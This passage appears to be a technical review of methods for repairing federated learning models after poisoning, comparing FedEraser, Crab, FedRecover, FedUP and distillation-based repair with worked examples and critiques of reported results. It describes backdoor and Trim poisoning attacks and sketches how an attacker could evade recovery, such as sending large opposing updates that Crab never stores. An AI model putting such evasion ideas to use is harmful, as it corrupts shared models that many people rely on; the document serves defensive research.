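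After a Trim attack, Crab's accuracy was 89.43% on MNIST, 87.67% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.07% on CIFAR-10.

The membership inference rate on MNIST fell to 37.97%, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign of successful removal. A rate so far below the 50% expected from random guessing is hard to interpret, because it can't mean that the model has forgotten more than it would have at 50%.

Storing less did not seem to harm recovery much. Crab's loss came close to FedEraser's after about 20 rounds of recovery, even though FedEraser had updates from every round in that comparison. But when the server kept only 30% of the rounds, accuracy was at its lowest and the attack success rate rose to nearly 15%. Accuracy also began to decline once the share of clients kept reached 80%.

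In the later MNIST tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, neither Crab nor FedEraser was clearly more accurate overall. FedEraser did better after the Trim attack (95.3% against Crab's 93.6%), and Crab did better after the backdoor attack (93.7% against 91.8%). Both were well below the 97.8% that retraining achieved.

Crab's own experiments were easier than they look because training lasted only 40 rounds. The retrained MNIST model's accuracy of 93.28% suggests that training was incomplete. In such a short run, an attacker has little time to do lasting damage, and the server has few rounds to choose from. If the loss fell by 90% over the 40 rounds, for instance, there would be 21 complete windows averaging fewer than two rounds each.

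Jiang and colleagues also used a mild version of the Trim attack. They picked a random 10% of the parameters in each malicious update and added noise to them or replaced them with random numbers, rather than computing the most damaging updates. Unlike coordinated errors, which add up, independent random errors partly cancel when the server averages them.

### When attackers influence what the server stores

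Crab's server decides what to store during training, before it knows which clients are malicious. It assumes that large changes in the model are important and that agreement with the aggregate is a sign of a useful contribution. These assumptions are reasonable while honest clients control the training, but its choices can favour the attackers when they don't.

In the one-parameter example, C sent +32 in round 1, while A sent −8 and B sent −12. The average was +4, so only C's update had the same sign as the average. If the server had kept only the update best aligned with the average, it would have stored the attacker's update and discarded both honest ones.

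With 20 clients, Crab stores 14 updates per round. If 10 clients are malicious and all of them rank among the best aligned, the server must rebuild that round from only 4 of the 10 honest updates after excluding the flagged clients. With 5 attackers, at least 9 of the 15 honest updates would remain, and with 2 attackers, at least 12 of 18. The danger is therefore greatest when many clients are malicious, which is also when recovery matters most.

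It is unclear how often this happened in the experiments. Jiang and colleagues recognise that the server may store malicious updates, and they exclude those updates during recovery, but this doesn't restore the honest updates that the malicious ones displaced. Their random version of the Trim attack is also unlikely to expose the problem, because noise tends to make an update agree less with the aggregate. A backdoor attacker who scales up its updates would be a harder test.

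The rollback rule can detect attackers that dominate the aggregate, because the server has stored their updates and can measure their influence, but it may miss an attacker that works against the aggregate. Suppose nine honest clients each send +1 and one attacker sends −5. The average is 0.4 instead of 1, so the attacker has cut the model's progress by more than half. Its update has a cosine similarity of −1 with the aggregate, the lowest possible, so the server doesn't store it and calculates a sensitivity of zero for that round.

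Jiang and colleagues argue that a sensitivity of zero means the malicious clients had a negligible effect. The example shows that this doesn't follow, because cosine similarity ignores length, and an update can point the wrong way and still be large enough to do serious damage. The server could avoid this mistake with little overhead by recording every client's total influence in each round, even if it stores only some of the updates in full.

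The choice of rounds has a similar weakness. KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they improved, so a round in which an attack made the model worse may rank above one in which the model learned something useful. A window also closes only after the loss has fallen by 10%. If a successful untargeted attack keeps the loss from falling, the server will keep filling its temporary buffer without ever selecting anything from it.

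The server also needs data to measure the loss and the change in predictions. Jiang and colleagues define both over the clients' full training set, which the server never sees. The server could use a small dataset of its own, or it could ask the clients to report the figures, but malicious clients could then lie about them.

None of the experiments with FedEraser or Crab involved an attacker who planned for the recovery. Cao and colleagues leave attacks on the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery to future work. An attacker who knew that the server used FedEraser could try to make the honest clients send updates as large as possible before the attack was detected, so that their records would contain only large updates. Against Crab, the attacker could send large updates that oppose the aggregate and rely on the server not to store them.

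## The case for estimating honest updates

FedEraser and Crab need new update directions from the remaining clients in every stored round that they replay. FedRecover needs nothing from the clients in most rounds, because the server replays all of training itself and estimates the update each remaining client would have sent if the attackers had never taken part. Cao and colleagues posted the method in 2022 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023.

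To estimate honest updates, the server needs the global model and every client's update from every round. It restarts training from the original run's initial parameters, which no attacker had influenced, and keeps the same learning rate, number of rounds and aggregation rule. Because it estimates each client's update separately, it can combine the estimates with a median or trimmed mean as easily as with FedAvg.

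### Correcting a stored update

The server knows what a client sent when it received the original, poisoned model. It wants to know what the same client would have sent from the recovered model. The client's data are the same in both cases, so the server only has to correct for the difference between the two models:

estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

H is the client's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged along the straight line between the two models. Multiplying H by the difference between the models gives the change in the gradient.

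Suppose a client's loss is (w − 3)². Its gradient is 2(w − 3), and its second derivative is 2 everywhere. If the original model was at w = 1, the client sent −4. If the recovered model is at 1.5 in the same round, the estimate is −4 + 2 · 0.5 = −3. The client would have computed 2(1.5 − 3), which is also −3.

In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, both honest clients have a second derivative of 1, so the server just adds the gap between the models to each stored update:

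| Round | Original w | Recovered w | A: stored → estimated | B: stored → estimated | Recovered w at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −8 → −8 | −12 → −12 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 5 | −10 → −3 | −14 → −7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −4 | 7.5 | −12 → −0.5 | −16 → −4.5 | 8.75 |

Retraining gives the same 5, 7.5 and 8.75. FedEraser ended at 12 and the plain replay at 18.

With the true average Hessian, the formula is exact for any loss whose gradient changes smoothly. Many neural networks don't quite meet that condition. For example, the gradient can jump in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. One of the four models that Cao and colleagues tested uses ReLU in both hidden layers. But a much larger source of error is that the server doesn't know H.

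### Learning the curvature from past differences

The server can't compute H because it has no access to the client's data, and H would be too large to store anyway. But the server needs only the product of H and one vector, the current gap between the models.

L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, approximates that product from a few earlier observations. Whenever a client sends a freshly computed update during recovery, the server records two differences:

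- Δw, the recovered model minus the original model in that round
- Δg, the client's new update minus its stored one

Since Δg is roughly H · Δw, each pair shows how H acts in one direction. In the example above, A could send its true update in round 2. The server would find Δw = 7 and Δg = 7, conclude that the slope is 1, and estimate round 3 without asking A again. (Round 1 reveals nothing, because both runs start from the same model.)

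With many parameters and one recorded pair, the approximation for a vector v is

Hv ≈ σ · (v − Δw · (Δw·v) / (Δw·Δw)) + Δg · (Δg·v) / (Δg·Δw)

where σ = (Δg·Δw) / (Δw·Δw) is the curvature along Δw, and a dot between two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The last term reproduces what the server has observed. The first term uses σ as a guess for directions that it has not observed.

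If a model has two parameters and its gradient changes at rate 1 in the first and rate 3 in the second, then Δw = (1, 1) gives Δg = (1, 3) and σ = 2. For a new gap of v = (1, 1), the formula gives (1, 3), which is correct. For v = (1, 0), it gives (1.25, −0.25), but the correct answer is (1, 0). The estimate is therefore good when the new gap resembles an old one and rougher otherwise.

FedRecover keeps two pairs per client by default. To combine them, the server puts the Δw's side by side as the columns of a matrix ΔW and the Δg's as the columns of ΔG. It computes A = ΔWᵀΔG and takes D, the diagonal of A, and L, the part below the diagonal. It then solves

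[ −D, Lᵀ ; L, σΔWᵀΔW ] · p = [ ΔGᵀv ; σΔWᵀv ]

for p, where semicolons separate the rows of blocks, and the approximation is

Hv ≈ σv − [ ΔG, σΔW ] · p

With two recorded pairs, the matrix on the left is only four by four. Cao and colleagues describe L in their listing as the lower triangular matrix of A, but an implementation has to leave out the diagonal. In the case of one parameter and one recorded pair, including the diagonal would make the correction zero.

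Two pairs cover very few of the directions in which a network with many thousands of parameters can move. The method presumably works because the gap between the two runs changes slowly, so the current v is similar to the gaps the server recorded a few rounds earlier.

Each client also needs its own curvature estimate. FLDetector, the detection method that predicts clients' updates, uses the same formula but shares one approximate Hessian among all clients. That is apparently good enough for spotting inconsistent clients, but when Cao and colleagues tried a shared Hessian for recovery, the model's accuracy could be close to that of random guessing.

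Random sampling adds another error. Cao and colleagues describe the method as though clients used all their data in every round, but in the experiments each client used one random mini-batch. Unless a client reuses its old mini-batches, Δg reflects the change in images as well as the change in the model. This noise matters most when the two models are close together, because the change in the gradient due to the model is then small.

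### Why the server still needs some exact updates

The loss (w − 3)² has the same curvature everywhere, unlike a neural network's loss. The loss w⁴/4, whose gradient is w³, has curvature that changes with w. If the server computes the slope of the gradient in a round when the original model is at 1 and the recovered model is at 1.2, the gradients are 1 and 1.728, so the slope is 0.728 / 0.2 = 3.64.

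Later, the original model is at 2 and the recovered model is at 2.2. The stored update is 8, and the server estimates 8 + 3.64 · 0.2 = 8.73. The true value is 10.65. The gap between the models is the same as before, but the curve is much steeper here, with an average slope of 13.24, so the server makes only about a quarter of the needed correction.

A bad estimate introduces a small error into the recovered model, and the server bases its next estimates on that model, so errors can build up over hundreds of rounds. FedRecover limits them by asking clients at four points for exact updates computed from their own data.

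In the first 20 rounds, the warm-up period, all remaining clients compute exact updates. These fill the records that the server needs to estimate later updates with L-BFGS, and they keep the recovered model accurate while the two runs begin to separate.

**Periodic correction.** After that, all remaining clients compute an exact update every tenth round. In the example, the server could use an exact update at 2.2 to calculate a slope of 13.24. If the original model then moved to 2.1 and the recovered one to 2.3, the new estimate would be 11.91, close to the true value of 12.17. The old slope would have given 9.99.

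**Abnormality fixing.** If any entry of a client's estimated update is larger than a threshold, the server discards the estimate and asks that client for the exact update. To set the threshold, the server finds, for each round, the value that at most one in a million entries in the remaining clients' stored updates exceed. It uses the largest of these values throughout the recovery.

In the last five rounds, called final tuning, all remaining clients compute exact updates. If training ended on an estimate, nothing would correct that estimate's error.

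Abnormality fixing catches only estimates that are too large. The 8.73 in the example was too small, so it would have passed. The threshold also comes from the poisoned run, in which an untargeted attack may have inflated the honest clients' updates. In the example with A, B and C, the stored honest updates reach a size of 16, while in honest training none would exceed 12. With a threshold of 16, the server would accept an estimate of −15 for A in round 3, although the correct value is −0.5.

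Cao and colleagues keep one shared record of Δw, which the server updates only in rounds when all clients respond, but the server updates a client's record of Δg whenever that client responds. After an abnormality fix, the client's newest Δg would therefore have no matching Δw, and the server would calculate the curvature from values from different rounds. An implementation could avoid this by keeping a separate record of Δw for each client.

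The scheme of occasional exact steps comes from *DeltaGrad* (2020), in which Wu, Dobriban and Davidson remove individual examples from a model trained on a single machine. DeltaGrad needs direct access to the training data, which a federated server lacks. FedRecover reuses DeltaGrad's L-BFGS code and applies the scheme to each client's updates.

DeltaGrad's version for general models also checks whether Δg and Δw point in broadly opposite directions (Δg·Δw ≤ 0). If they do, the loss curves downwards between the two models and L-BFGS becomes unreliable, so DeltaGrad takes an exact step and doesn't record the pair. FedRecover's published algorithm has no such check, although the loss of a neural network often curves downwards in some regions.

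### A ninefold saving for clients

The default settings largely determine how much work clients avoid. In a run of 2,000 rounds, warm-up takes 20 exact rounds and final tuning takes 5. That leaves 1,975, and periodic correction makes 197 of those exact:

20 + 5 + 197 = 222

Each client therefore computes an update in 11.1% of the rounds and saves 88.9% of the work of retraining. For 80 remaining clients, that is 17,760 updates instead of 160,000. The server estimates the other updates.

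Abnormality fixing requires clients to compute a few extra updates. After a backdoor attack on MNIST with the trimmed mean, individual clients saved between 88.5% and 88.9% of their computation, so none had to compute more than about eight extra updates. The narrow range also means that no client did much more work than the others.

Shorter runs save less because warm-up and final tuning take up a larger share of them. At 1,000 rounds, the defaults require 122 exact rounds, a saving of about 88%. At 200 rounds, they require 42, a saving of 79%.

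Clients must also be reachable throughout the recovery because every tenth round includes a correction. If a hospital has left permanently, the server could keep correcting the hospital's stored updates but could not refresh its estimate of the hospital's curvature. The published algorithm assumes that every remaining client responds when asked.

### What FedRecover recovered

Cao and colleagues prove that FedRecover's model stays close to the retrained one only for strongly convex losses, so the case for using it on neural networks rests on experiments. They used four datasets:

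| Dataset | Task | Clients | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | 100 | 2,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Classify images of clothing | 100 | 2,000 |
| Purchase | Assign shoppers to one of 100 purchase styles | 100 | 1,000 |
| HAR | Recognise six activities, such as walking, from phone sensors | 30 | 1,000 |

HAR has the most realistic split, because each client holds the data of one real person. By default, a fifth of the clients on every dataset were malicious. They used either the Trim attack or a backdoor in every round, and they knew the honest clients' data and updates. For each attack, Cao and colleagues tested FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean.

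In these experiments, FedRecover's test error and attack success rates were similar to those of retraining. In the hardest backdoor case on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and the server combined updates with the trimmed mean. FedRecover matched retraining's 7% test error rate and 1% attack success rate in that case, with 88% less client work.

Without the correction, the stored updates are nearly useless. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of 85% to 90% on MNIST when the stored updates are replayed alone. Random guessing among the ten digits would give an error rate of 90%.

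To see which parts of the method matter, Cao and colleagues removed them one at a time. These results are for recovery from the Trim attack with the trimmed mean:

| Version | MNIST: error | MNIST: client work saved | Purchase: error | Purchase: client work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedRecover | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| No estimated updates | 61% | 89% | – | – |
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
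| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |

In the version without estimated updates, clients train only in the scheduled exact rounds and the server does nothing in between. This version has an error of 61%, which shows that the estimated rounds help train the model. However, it is a weak baseline because it stops after 222 small steps with a learning rate meant for 2,000. A server limited to 222 rounds would probably use larger steps.

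That version also had an attack success rate of 15% after the backdoor attack, compared with 1% for full FedRecover. The higher rate is probably due to the model's poor accuracy rather than a surviving backdoor, since the model started clean and learned only from honest clients. A model that gets 61% of ordinary images wrong will put some triggered images in the attacker's class by accident.

The estimates quickly go wrong without periodic correction. With only warm-up and final tuning scheduled, clients should have saved almost 99% of the work on MNIST, but they saved 93%, so the threshold must have triggered in about 6% of rounds, or roughly 115 times per client. The error was still 37%.

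Adding abnormality fixing to the other measures reduced the MNIST error from 26% to 7%, and each client computed only about 8 to 28 extra updates, as estimated from the rounded savings. A few very bad estimates apparently cause most of the error. On Purchase, final tuning mattered more, and it also made the results more consistent over ten runs.

The settings don't need to be exact. Increasing the warm-up or final tuning beyond the default barely changed the error on MNIST. Correcting more often than every tenth round helped very little, but correcting much less often raised the error.

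FedRecover saves clients less computation when their data are uneven. Cao and colleagues measured unevenness on a scale from 0.1, where every client has the same mix of digits, to 1, and used 0.5 by default. As unevenness increased, FedRecover stayed about as accurate as retraining, but after the Trim attack its estimates crossed the threshold more often, so clients had to compute exact updates more often.

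All of these models were small. The image models had two convolutional layers, and the others had one or two hidden layers. Cao and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10, on which many other recovery methods have performed poorly.

### Weaker results in later tests

Other researchers have since run FedRecover as a baseline for their own methods. Wang, Ma and colleagues used nearly the original MNIST set-up, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 2,000 rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues used their own set-up, with 20 clients and 200 rounds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, compared FedRecover with a version for networks without a central server.

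| Test | Setting | FedRecover's error | Retraining's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | MNIST, Trim attack, FedAvg | 5% | 5% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | MNIST, Trim attack, median | 11% | 7% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | MNIST, Trim attack, trimmed mean | 15% | 6% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | MNIST, Trim attack, FedAvg | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | MNIST, backdoor, FedAvg | 9.6% | 2.2% |
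| Li, Wu and colleagues | MNIST, FedAvg | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | HAR, FedAvg | 12.8% | 5.4% |

In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, FedRecover removed the backdoor nearly as well as retraining did, leaving an attack success rate of 0.5% against 0.3%. But it lost accuracy on ordinary inputs, where it did worse than both FedEraser and Crab.

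Their set-up differed from the original in a way that probably hurts FedRecover. Each client made five passes over its data per round and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Each update therefore combines many gradients computed as the model changes, whereas FedRecover's formula treats it as one gradient computed at one model. A matrix can still describe how such an update responds to a different starting model, but it is generally not symmetric, and L-BFGS can only produce symmetric matrices. This limitation matters because several local passes per round are common in practice.

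Wang, Ma and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because their settings were so close to the original ones. They found an error of 15% with the trimmed mean, whereas Cao and colleagues had reported 7%. When they ran FedRecover on a history without an attack, the error was only 7% with the trimmed mean and 5% with the median, compared with 15% and 11% after the Trim attack.

One would expect that pattern from the formula, because the server has to extrapolate further when an attack drives the original model further from where honest training would have taken it. But FedAvg does not fit the pattern, with an error of 5% after the attack and 6% without one, so the evidence is suggestive at best. As with the tests of FedEraser, everyone who ran these comparisons had a competing method to promote.

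Wang, Ma and colleagues' own method, UnlearnGuard, keeps the estimator but compares each estimate with the client's stored updates instead of making corrections on a fixed schedule.

### Recovery without a central server

FedRecover requires the server to keep every client's updates, and updates can reveal private data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who broke into the server after training could find the whole history. Li, Wu and colleagues designed PDLRecover to avoid this. Its clients communicate directly, and none sees another's update.

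Each client hides its update with Shamir's secret sharing. It chooses a random polynomial whose value at zero is the update and gives every other client a share, which is the polynomial's value at a different point. Clients can reconstruct the polynomial only by combining enough shares. They can also add their shares of different updates, which lets them reconstruct the sum of all updates without revealing any single one. This restricts the method to averaging, because a median needs the individual values.

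In tests with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious, training lasted 1,000 rounds. Recovery used 81 exact rounds: the first 25, the last 25, and every 30th round in between. After recovery from a backdoor attack, accuracy was about 91% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 92% on HAR, roughly two percentage points below retraining. Recovery took about a third less time than retraining, a much smaller saving than one would expect from the number of exact rounds.

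Each client runs L-BFGS on its own shares, and the clients then combine the results. This would be correct only if running L-BFGS on a sum gave the same answer as running it on each part and adding the results. It doesn't, because the formula multiplies Δg by itself. In the two-parameter example, Δg = (1, 3) gave an estimate of (1.25, −0.25) for v = (1, 0). Splitting Δg into (1, 0) and (0, 3), running the formula on each and adding the results gives (2, −1) instead.

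Li, Wu and colleagues did not report a run without the estimated updates, so the good accuracy may be due mostly to the 81 exact rounds.

### FedHAN and asynchronous training

FedRecover also assumes that the server waits for every client's update in each round. In many real systems, waiting for slow phones would delay training, so the server moves on once it has received a set number of updates. Some of these are stale, meaning that the client computed them from an older global model. Weak devices may also train only part of the model.

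*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye et al., 2025) combines training, detection and recovery for this setting. The server keeps each client's latest update and uses it to fill in the parameters missing from the client's next partial update. It multiplies the weight of a stale update by 0.9 for each round of delay. It flags clients whose updates are unusually far from the global one.

When the server flags a client, it goes back m rounds to a model it assumes is clean and replays only those rounds, using FedRecover's formula with exact updates early on and at regular intervals. It therefore has to store only the last m rounds of history. But, as with Crab, any influence the attackers had before that point stays in the starting model, and the server has to choose m without knowing when the attack began.

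The formula also fits stale updates poorly. FedHAN corrects a stored update using the gap between the recovered and original models in the current round, although the client may have computed that update several rounds earlier. Suppose a client with the loss (w − 3)² computed its update at w = 0.8 and sent −4.4, and the original model has since reached 1. If the recovered model is at 1.5, the server estimates −4.4 + 2 · 0.5 = −3.4, while a fresh update would be −3. A client in the recovered run would have been late too, so the estimate may still be close to what it would have sent, as long as the gap between the two runs had changed little since the client computed its update.

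Wang, Ye and colleagues tested recovery with 50 clients, of which 5, 10 or 20 were malicious, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report accuracy about 7% higher than FedEraser and Crab, and an attack success rate of about 12.7% after a backdoor attack. The server detected the attackers in round 50, and the team compared the methods at round 60. At such an early stage, a method that starts from a partly trained model has an advantage over one that starts from scratch. The team did not include FedRecover, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from estimating updates and how much from the later starting point.

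## The case for repairing the poisoned model directly

Most of what a poisoned model has learned came from honest clients. After the backdoor attack on MNIST, the poisoned model classified ordinary digits as accurately as a retrained one. FedEraser and FedRecover go back to the initial parameters and rebuild what the honest clients contributed. A server that repairs the poisoned model directly keeps those contributions and tries to remove only the attackers'.

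Repair can also put a safe model back in service much sooner. FedUP, a method that deletes selected parts of the model, needed one to four rounds of further training in its own paper's tests, while retraining needed 19 to 75. Repair methods store little history, and some store none.

The drawback is that repair starts from a model known to be contaminated, so unlike retraining, it can leave a removed client's backdoor in place. Without the trigger, the server has no direct way to check whether the backdoor remains.

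### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the poisoned model further on clean data. A server with its own clean, labelled dataset can do this without any clients. Cao and colleagues tried it on MNIST, making 100 passes over the server's data. They needed about 1,000 images to bring the test error and attack success rates close to FedRecover's.

A thousand images is a small part of MNIST's 60,000 training images, but more than the 600 that an average client held. The images also had to be representative, because the test error was much higher when the ten digits appeared in different proportions from the training data. Collecting 1,000 handwritten digits is easy enough, but hospitals often use federated learning because nobody can gather their data in one place.

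The remaining clients could do the fine-tuning instead, but they have no correctly labelled images containing the trigger, which would help counteract a backdoor. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), Wu, Zhu and colleagues removed one attacker from a group of ten clients and let the other nine continue training. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, the attack success rate afterwards was still between 76% and 100%.

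On MNIST it was 77.2%, which is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' success on the same dataset. The attacks differed, and 100 passes over a small dataset may change the parameters more than some extra rounds of federated training.

### Subtracting the attacker's updates

Wu and colleagues take out the attacker's contribution before any further training. Throughout the original training, the server keeps a running sum of the changes that each client has sent. Once a detector flags client i, the server subtracts that client's share from the final model:

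w′ = w − (1/N) · (sum of all changes sent by client i)

N is the number of clients, and the division by N reflects the averaging in each round. The method therefore needs an aggregation rule that averages, since with a median no fixed share of the model comes from any one client.

The formula ignores the attacker's effect on what the other clients sent. In the one-parameter example, subtracting C's contribution gave 12, while retraining gave 8.75. Wu and colleagues also considered averaging the other clients' updates again as if there had always been N − 1 clients. In the example, this is the same as the plain replay, which gave 18. They chose instead to treat the attacker as a client that took part but always sent zeros, because this doesn't magnify the errors in the other clients' updates.

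Storage is light. For 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, FedRecover needs 200,000 stored updates, while subtraction needs 100 sums.

But subtraction alone can wreck the model. Accuracy on a set of German traffic signs fell from 99.7% to 11.2%. Wu and colleagues repair the damage with knowledge distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The model left after subtraction is the student, and the original poisoned model is the teacher. The server runs unlabelled images through both and adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's.

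Probabilities carry more information than a bare answer, because they also show which wrong answers the teacher finds plausible. To bring this out, the server divides both models' raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the teacher's scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 4, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the student learns more about the second and third classes. The loss is

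T² · KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

where KL is the divergence that Crab uses to choose rounds, and T² offsets the weaker gradients that softened probabilities produce.

A backdoored model used as the teacher still behaves normally on images without the trigger. If the server's images don't contain the trigger, the student can't learn the backdoor from the teacher's answers.

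The next table gives accuracy on ordinary inputs, followed by the attack success rate. The traffic-sign attacker made the model classify "stop" signs as "speed limit 120 km/h". In the film reviews, the trigger was an added sentence that reversed the model's classification of the review as positive or negative.

| Data | Poisoned model | Further training only | Subtraction only | Subtraction and distillation | Retraining |
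|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% / 98.9% | 99.2% / 77.2% | 93.6% / 0.1% | 98.7% / 0.3% | 98.7% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16 network) | 84.1% / 96.2% | 84.2% / 94.3% | 32.9% / 0% | 84.8% / 2.2% | 84.3% / 3.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.7% / 96.0% | 99.7% / 86.5% | 11.2% / 0% | 99.2% / 0% | 99.6% / 0% |
| Film reviews | 92.4% / 100% | 92.2% / 100% | 91.6% / 5.6% | 92.9% / 7.5% | 92.4% / 8.9% |

Wu and colleagues write that subtracting the attacker's updates guarantees removal of the backdoor, because the initial model was clean and only those updates introduced it. That would follow if each update affected the model's answers separately. In a neural network, however, the effects interact, and the honest clients computed many of their updates from a backdoored model.

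The zeros in the "subtraction only" column also don't prove that subtraction removed the backdoor, since a traffic-sign model that is right 11% of the time would rarely give the attacker's answer whether or not the backdoor remained. The results after distillation are much better evidence, because the model works again and the backdoor is still gone.

Subtraction evidently breaks the backdoor, and the model can then be repaired either by server distillation or by training on the remaining clients. When those clients trained the subtracted CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate was 0.6%, compared with 94.3% after the same kind of training without subtraction. Distilling the teacher into the subtracted model gave 84.8% accuracy, but distilling it into a randomly initialised network gave only 78.6%. The subtracted model had therefore kept something useful, even though its accuracy before repair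 was only 32.9%.

### When distillation passes on the harm

The server needs images that resemble the clients' data. Wu and colleagues gave it about as many images as one client held, which for MNIST means several thousand, and drew them from the same distribution. The images don't need labels, so they are easier to find than data for fine-tuning.

Some of those images could contain the trigger, especially when the attacker uses a natural feature, such as stripes on a car, rather than an added white square. Wu and colleagues tested this by mixing triggered images into the distillation data for MNIST, repeating the experiment ten times. The backdoor did not return as long as triggered images made up less than 10% of the data. Striped cars are far rarer than that in CIFAR-10, where the researchers found 21 among 6,000 images.

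Distillation is a poor choice after an untargeted attack, because the student copies whatever mistakes the teacher makes on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 31.3% after a Trim attack would teach a student mostly wrong answers. The same problem arises with targeted attacks that need no trigger. If malicious cars have taught a model to classify uneven roads as smooth, it will also misclassify uneven roads in the server's clean photographs, and the student will learn the same error.

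Liu and Papadimitratos, who study that road attack, also subtract an attacker's averaged past updates, but they do it during training, as soon as the server excludes the client. The attacker's effects on other clients' updates, which the subtraction ignores, have then had less time to build up, and the remaining clients can correct the model as training continues.

### Why an attacker can't do its own unlearning

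Halimi and colleagues have the departing client reverse its own training, and their results on MNIST look excellent. With ten clients, one of which had put a trigger on 80% of its images, the backdoor worked on 92.3% of triggered test images. After that client reversed its training and the others trained for one round, this fell to 8.7%, slightly below the 9.9% of a retrained model. Accuracy on ordinary images was 94.3%, compared with 97.3% for the retrained model.

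The client in this experiment was not hostile, however. Halimi and colleagues used the backdoor only to test whether the model had forgotten the client's data, and the client ran the procedure honestly on its triggered images. The server could not have used those images itself because it had never seen them.

Requiring the returned model to stay close to the average of the other clients' models would not stop an attacker. That average still had an attack success rate of 89.5%, because every honest client had started its last round from the backdoored global model. The attacker could return the average unchanged and stay within the limit.

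### FedUP

FedUP repairs the model without the attackers' participation. Romandini and colleagues assume that updates from honest and malicious clients conflict most on the weights (the parameters on the connections between units) that matter most to the attack. If the server sets those weights to zero, the model has to relearn them from honest clients only.

The server needs the previous global model and the models that clients sent in the last round before recovery. It then takes these steps:

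1. It averages the flagged clients' models to get M, and the remaining clients' models to get B.
2. It gives each weight the score (M − B)² · W, where W is that weight's value in the previous global model.
3. In each convolutional or fully connected layer, it selects the weights with the highest scores.
4. It sets those weights to zero in B, which already excludes the attackers' latest models.
5. The remaining clients train the result for a few rounds.

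Multiplying by W is supposed to favour large weights, because they have more influence on the model's output. But a weight can be large and negative, and the published algorithm uses W with its sign:

| W | M | B | (M − B)² | Score as published | Score using the size of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
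| −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.225 |

The published formula ranks the last weight lowest, even though that weight is large and strongly contested. Romandini and colleagues describe the rule in terms of magnitude, so an implementation should presumably use the size of W.

The server also has to decide how many weights to remove. Too few may leave the attack in place, and too many destroy useful knowledge. When clients have similar data, malicious updates stand out and the model relearns quickly, so the server can remove more. Romandini and colleagues measure the cosine similarity s of the clients' last layers, rescale it as z = (s − 0.5) / 0.5, and suggest removing the fraction

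P = 0.14 · z⁵ + 0.01

With evenly mixed data, the clients had a similarity of 0.99, for which the formula gives a share of 14%, and shares of 10–12% worked best in the experiments. With uneven data, the similarity was 0.89, the formula gives 5%, and 3–6% worked best.

The FedUP experiments used 5, 10 and 20 clients, of which between 30% and just under half were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients swapped a tenth of their labels, choosing classes that the model already tended to confuse. In the backdoor attack, they put a white square on a tenth of their images. The table gives the results for 9 attackers among 20 clients. "False labels learned" is the share of the attackers' falsified examples to which the model gave the false label.

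| Attack | Clients' data | Test accuracy before → after | False labels learned before → after | Same, after retraining | Rounds: FedUP / retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | Even | 79% → 79% | 42% → 4% | 5% | 2 / 67 |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 79% → 79% | 29% → 8% | 7% | 2 / 66 |
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | Even | 83% → 82% | 69% → 6% | 5% | 1 / 35 |
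| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | Uneven | 89% → 88% | 24% → 6% | 5% | 2 / 41 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Even | 75% → 74% | 93% → 3% | 2% | 3 / 37 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 73% → 71% | 90% → 3% | 2% | 2 / 47 |

The choice of which weights to remove matters. Removing the same number of weights at random left part of the backdoor in place after ten rounds, and so did further training with no removal. Removing the largest weights in the attackers' models worked, but accuracy took eight to ten rounds to recover, and sometimes didn't recover fully. This method also deletes weights on which the honest clients agree with the attackers.

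These figures are for the best removal share in each setting. A real server would have to guess that share because it has no triggered images on which to test different values. Romandini and colleagues say that a share slightly too high or too low adds a few rounds of training but otherwise makes little difference.

### Negating a whole layer

In *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies every weight in one layer, usually the first, by −1, and the remaining clients then train the model. The server doesn't look for the attackers' weights, and it needs no stored history or data.

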